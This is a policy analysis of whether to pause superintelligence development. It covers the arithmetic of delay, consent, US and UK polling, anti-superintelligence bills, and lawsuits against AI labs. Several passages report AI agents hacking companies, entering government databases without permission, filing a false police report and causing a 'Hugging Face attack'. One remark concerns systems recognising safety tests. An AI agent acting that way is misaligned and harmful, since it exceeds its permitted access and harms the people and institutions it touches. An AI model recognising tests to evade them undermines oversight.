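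One could also doubt that anyone should accept large losses now for benefits over the next billion years. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects that nobody can predict a decision's effects over such a long time. This is a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts about the far future, but extinction is an exception because we can easily predict that an extinct species will have no descendants.

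Waiting is also risky for future generations. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment but leaves humanity exposed for longer to other threats, such as engineered pathogens, that a safe superintelligence could reduce. Delay is the better choice if the risk from AI is large compared with those threats. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

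### Keeping the choice open

Extinction is permanent, unlike a halt, which people can end if it turns out to be a mistake. Jones cites Acemoglu and Lensman, who found that delaying a powerful technology can be best when its harms are partly irreversible. The delay is especially valuable if people learn something from it.

Suppose a planned superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of a fatal flaw, and a few years of tests would find four out of five such flaws. If the tests find nothing, the remaining risk is 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or about 2.2 percent. If they find a flaw, researchers can try to repair it before anyone launches the system. Bostrom agrees that people should wait longer when tests keep failing, and he doesn't favour a fixed date. But the tests have to work even if the system recognises them, and the people in charge have to be willing to act on the results.

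A delay is irreversible for anyone who dies during it. Bostrom observes that old, sick and poor people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay.

### Consent

A calculation of average benefit also leaves out whether people agree to the gamble. Haggstrom thinks most people would be appalled at the idea of risking extinction in 2030 for a chance to live a thousand years. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent first. He doesn't require everyone's consent, because a single refusal would then amount to a ban.

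Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that one can work out what would be good for a patient and still leave the decision to her. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a company permission to act on the result, and he doesn't explain in his paper who should decide.

A world vote would solve only part of the problem. If 60 percent of people agreed to the launch, 3.3 billion would still face the risk against their will. Governments impose some risks on unwilling minorities, for example by allowing cars, but those risks are much smaller, and society can later reverse the decision. Informed consent would also be hard to get while experts disagree widely about the odds.

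A halt can override people's wishes too. An 80-year-old who would gladly accept the risks of superintelligence might lose her only chance of a much longer life. But a halt would leave her with the dangers she already faces, while a developer who launches a superintelligence exposes everyone to a new one. So I would put the greater burden of justification on the developer, even if the expected benefits are large.

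### How much safer a five-year delay must make it

To be worthwhile, a temporary halt would have to lower the risk enough to make up for the deaths during the delay. Suppose a superintelligence launched immediately would have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and a halt would postpone the launch by five years. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the population, so 3.7 percent would die in those five years.

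Take Bostrom's assumption that survivors of a successful launch live for 1,400 years. An immediate launch then gives each person 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 expected years. With a delay, people first live for another 4.9 years on average, and the 96.3 percent who are still alive then face the remaining risk *p*. The two choices are equally good when

4.9 + 0.963 × 1,400 × (1 − *p*) = 1,260,

which gives *p* = 6.9 percent. Safety work would have to cut the risk by about a third in five years. Other assumptions give very different results:

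| What people hope to gain or protect | Yearly loss while waiting | The risk must fall from 10% to below |
|---|---|---|
| Lives of 1,400 years | 0.75% of people die | 6.9% |
| Lives of 1,400 years | 2.5% of people die, as Bostrom assumes | Even zero risk isn't enough |
| 20 extra years of life | 0.75% of people die | 9.7% |
| Humanity's survival alone | 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes (illustrative) | 9.5% |

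Bostrom gets his annual death rate of 2.5 percent by spreading deaths evenly over the average 40 years people have left, as if one person in 40 died each year. The actual rate is less than a third of that, because most people alive today won't die for decades. His table of waiting times therefore overstates the harm of short delays.

A higher starting risk also makes delay easier to justify. If an immediate launch had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, cutting the risk to 48.4 percent would be enough to justify delay, even if survivors could expect to live 1,400 years. People who died during the delay would have lost only a 50 percent chance of living that long. Delay would also do less harm if narrow medical AI, which MIRI's draft allows, saved some people in the meantime.

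Nobody knows whether researchers could cut a 10 percent risk by a third in five years. If Amodei is right that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, a five-year halt could pass the 6.9 percent test. But a delay without progress on aligning a superintelligence would fail every test in the table.

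## Whether a halt can win political support while people depend on the models

Even a halt that would save lives on balance needs governments willing to impose it. Some people think deployment makes governments less willing every year because it gives more people a reason to defend the models. Users don't want to lose a useful tool, firms have reorganised their work around it, investors have money in it, and governments fear that a rival would keep building. But deployment could also create opponents. Someone who had never heard of a language model in 2022 may since have read about a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot or seen a data centre built nearby.

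### Whether use has won people over

Support for slowing AI development doesn't seem to have fallen as use grew, as it should have if use turned people into defenders of the models. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports a 2023 poll in which 72 percent of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports a similar question that Quinnipiac University asked American adults in September 2026. Thirty percent wanted to pause the development of powerful systems until someone could assess their safety, 47 percent wanted to slow it for the same reason, 14 percent liked the current pace, and 5 percent wanted to go faster. Between the two polls, ChatGPT's weekly users grew roughly tenfold. The questions and samples differ too much to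 read anything into the rise from 72 percent to a combined 77 percent, but a large fall would probably have shown up.

Another Quinnipiac poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it grew more negative. According to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI. But Gallup had recorded improving attitudes over the previous two years, when use was also growing, so wider use evidently doesn't push opinion in one direction.

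National averages could hide a split between contented users and increasingly hostile non-users. Age might help to separate the two groups, since younger people tend to use AI more, but polls disagree about how age affects concern. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60 in an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports the opposite from June. Asked whether they were more excited about AI's growth or more concerned about its risks, 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 chose concern, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and older. Someone can be excited about AI and still think it is moving too fast, which may explain part of the difference.

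The evidence that visible harm creates opposition is also mixed. Despite the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, 53 percent of Americans in late September expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, about the same share as in March. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area did grow, from 65 to 72 percent, according to 최 in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, which links local resistance to electricity prices and fears about jobs. Most people may care more about their electricity bills than about a break-in at a company they had never heard of.

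Deployment has more clearly created defenders among investors. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that on November 9, police arrested five people outside Anthropic's Manhattan offices who were protesting its planned share sale, which they feared could help crash the economy. Three days later, four nonprofits sued to stop Anthropic and its rivals from building more advanced models. The share sale still went ahead the following week, and everyone who bought in stands to lose money if a court freezes the company's development. Investors are far fewer than voters, but they have more at stake and can pay for lobbying.

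### What people say they would accept

The June survey by the AI Policy Institute, which polled 1,007 likely voters, is the most useful because it compared the same ban with two alternatives. The ban would prohibit systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred it to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent. But when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, they preferred the standards by 66 to 21 percent. So most voters want the government to act, but a ban is usually not their first choice.

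Support for the ban over no regulation seems to have grown. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that in January 2025 the institute found that 48 percent favored a ban and 18 percent favored no regulation. The share favoring no regulation has hardly changed since then, while the undecided share has fallen from about a third to a fifth. The earlier survey sampled Americans in general rather than likely voters, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

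In the June survey, 82 percent also agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Only 21 percent chose a ban over standards, though such a condition would for now work as a ban on superintelligence. The results differ partly because people tend to agree with a statement when a pollster reads it out without a competing option. But voters may also prefer a condition, which a company could one day meet, to a prohibition. Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group, got a similar result when it asked whether AI companies should "be required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them". Seventy-six percent of American adults said yes, and 12 percent said no.

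British opinion seems similar, though the polling is older. In a January 2025 YouGov poll reported by *TIME*, 60 percent of British adults favoured a law against developing "smarter-than-human" AI. ControlAI, which campaigns for such a law, commissioned the poll.

| Proposal | Who answered | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control | US likely voters, June 2026 | 82% |
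| Companies must prove that systems are safe before release | US adults, October 2025 | 76% |
| A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, instead of no regulation | US likely voters, June 2026 | 63% |
| A law against smarter-than-human AI | British adults, January 2025 | 60% |
| A pause on powerful systems, when slowing down is also an option | US adults, September 2026 | 30% |
| A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, instead of mandatory standards | US likely voters, June 2026 | 21% |

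When pollsters offer a milder option, a fifth to a third of Americans still choose a halt. Most would rather slow down, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarizes its September poll the same way. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports much higher support for a bill that would include a pause. The bill's sponsors didn't unveil it until two weeks after the article appeared, so few respondents can have known the details. Support for a proposal also usually falls once opponents campaign against it.

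Few Americans seem to think that AI should never have been built. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5 percent disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. In answer to a separate question, 35.6 percent agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create it. There is even less evidence of support for withdrawing existing models. Pollsters have asked about future systems, safety rules and the pace of development, but not whether people would give up a chatbot they already use. A voter may well want OpenAI to stop at its present model but be furious if the government switched that model off.

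The same public has little confidence in the institutions that would have to impose a halt. A Fox News poll found that 63 percent of registered voters doubted the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Supporters of a halt therefore can't assume that people who are dissatisfied with AI companies trust the government to police them.

### Two bills against superintelligence

On September 8, 2026, Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, introduced a bill in Parliament that would ban developing superintelligence in Britain and require the government to lead efforts towards an international ban. Miotti, whose organisation ControlAI promotes the bill, calls it the world's first to prohibit superintelligence. Sobel has support from several parties, and within days of Coxon's warning more than 70 parliamentarians had urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the bill.

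That is a respectable start, but the House of Commons alone has 650 members, and bills from ordinary MPs rarely become law unless the government finds time for them. The bill would affect one leading developer, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. It couldn't stop DeepMind's colleagues in California from carrying on, so most of its value would depend on what other countries did next.

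In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on September 23. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, led by a Cabinet member, to police the industry. Congress has not passed the bill.

The bill's ban is permanent, so it is stricter than the conditional prohibition in the October 2025 statement. A later Congress could repeal the law, but supporters of a permanent ban still give up the strongest political argument for a halt, which is that they are asking companies to wait for proof. They also need a stronger moral case, because a permanent ban would deny people the benefits of superintelligence even if researchers learned to make it safe.

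### The suit against five companies

On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, in San Francisco rather than wait for new legislation. The plaintiffs, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing systems more capable than their best current models. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* reports that the order would also forbid work on AI designed to keep improving itself without human oversight. People could keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini during the halt.

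Their case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice that violates another law can be unlawful under this statute. The plaintiffs say the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health of the community or to people's use of their property, including their computers. If the judge agrees, the court can order the companies to stop the practice. Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, which carries the plaintiffs' announcement, lists some of the harm they cite: AI agents have hacked companies, got into government databases without permission and submitted a false police report.

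Private plaintiffs must also show that they have lost money or property of their own. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the nonprofits say the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other work they had planned. That could meet this requirement, because the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it isn't just paying for the lawsuit.

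Connecting the harm to such a sweeping remedy is harder. A judge could find that OpenAI's agents caused a nuisance in July and order the company to isolate its tests properly. To freeze development at five companies, the judge would have to assess contested forecasts about systems that don't exist yet and conclude that no narrower order could protect the public. The plaintiffs have one unusual advantage in being able to quote the defendants, and their complaint draws on warnings from Amodei and Musk. An executive who has spoken publicly about the destruction of civilisation can't easily tell a court that the idea is absurd.

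The plaintiffs also attack the argument from inevitability. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* quotes them as writing that no other industry may treat "its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. They have a point about responsibility, since a food company that sells contaminated meat can't defend itself by saying that a competitor would have sold it instead. But the replaceability argument is partly a prediction, and an appeal to fairness doesn't show that the prediction is false. The choice of defendants is a better answer, because an order against all five would come close to a joint American halt. The replaceability argument is much weaker against a joint halt, though Chinese developers would remain outside the court's reach.

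The plaintiffs want the freeze to last until the technology is under control, while Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* describes it as lasting until guardrails are in place. A government could write guardrails within a year, but researchers may need decades to learn how to control a superintelligence. No court had ordered the freeze by the end of November.

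### The states' suits

State governments have sued OpenAI alone. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued in June 2026, accusing the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. In September he asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in mid-November. In October eight more states sued, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

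These cases are the best evidence that deployment creates opposition. They began with harm to children who used ChatGPT, and state attorneys general are now using them to seek limits on products nobody has built. But relying on those harms also weakens the legal argument for such limits, because an order against recursive self-improvement would not protect a teenager who uses the current chatbot.

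California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed on November 16. His suit concerns the Hugging Face attack and calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. In Florida it also said it would work with states on rules for the whole industry. Such rules would be better, but that doesn't excuse the company whose agents did the damage.

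Almost nobody has asked a court to take an existing model away from the public. One exception is a Hawaii resident who sued OpenAI in 2025 to keep products such as ChatGPT out of the state until the company could show adequate safety measures. Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, which reprints his essay about the case, notes OpenAI's response that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. The five companies may well make the same argument in San Francisco.

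### The White House and China

President Donald Trump has so far disagreed with most voters. He opposes slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and in September he told the United Nations that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On September 29, after a lunch with technology executives, he announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to independent evaluations of their models and regular meetings on good practice. The accord is voluntary, creates no binding federal rules, and does not ban superintelligence or pause development.

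It also depends on people the public distrusts. In the Quinnipiac poll released the next day, 74 percent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 percent wanted to require those companies to meet independent safety standards.

Americans care about competing with China on AI, but they rank safety higher. In a Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent said it was important to keep competing, while 81 percent put safety ahead of staying in the lead. The Associated Press and NORC found that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she couldn't accept the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

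Support for an American pause in polls might not last if a Chinese company released a clearly better model during it. Trump could then point to a visible loss, while supporters of the pause could point only to a disaster that hadn't happened. This seems a more serious threat to a long halt than users' fondness for their chatbots. Miotti's answer is to combine a domestic ban with agreements between individual countries. The United States and its allies would use their control over chips to check compliance and deter anyone from building superintelligence, without creating a global regulator.

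The administration has shown some willingness to stop models. Vice President JD Vance has told AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". In June the government cited national security when it directed Anthropic to stop providing a model, according to the law firm Cravath (2026). So the government has the power to intervene, but a halt would require the president to see advanced AI as a danger to the country and not mainly as an advantage over its rivals.

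The companies don't agree on binding rules either. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for the laws Amodei proposed for frontier developers in November. Endorsing a slower pace in general, as Altman and Musk did in September, is much easier than supporting a regulator that could block your next product.

### Positions in between

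Several proposals fall between a voluntary accord and a ban. The same week that Trump rejected an international scheme, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the declaration on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked for enforceable measures. He wants governments to license companies before they develop or release a system, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement. These measures would leave most of the industry running while targeting recursive self-improvement, which Hubinger and Narayanan both regard as especially important, though they disagree about much else.

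After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue, which it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. Neither country has to slow down as a result. But the two governments couldn't negotiate a halt without a channel like this, and exchanging information about accidents would help each judge whether the other was frightened too. The announcement also shows that a president who dislikes global schemes may still deal directly with one rival.

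Some AI company employees have taken an intermediate position in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Employees have disproportionate influence over a halt. If only a few hundred people are critical to frontier work, a refusal by half of them would delay the next model far more than a boycott by a million customers. But signing a letter is a much smaller step than refusing to work or resigning as Coxon did.

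### What a new Congress could do

Democrats won back control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take over in January 2027. Their leaders stress the need to regulate AI, but that doesn't mean they support the Sanders–Casar bill. The bill expires with the old Congress unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

The new majority will decide which bills reach a vote. Its committees can summon executives and demand internal documents, which might reveal how often models misbehave before release. It can attach conditions to government spending, and it can refuse to pass a law that overrides state AI rules. Blocking such a law would be popular, since only 16 percent of voters in the AI Policy Institute's June survey wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

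Passing a halt would be much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Mandatory standards seem likelier to win those votes, because 77 percent of Republican voters prefer standards to no regulation. If the standards let a regulator block any model that its developer can't show to be safe, they could produce a halt without a vote for a ban.

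Congress can't negotiate with China on its own. A treaty needs a president who wants one and then two thirds of the Senate, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.
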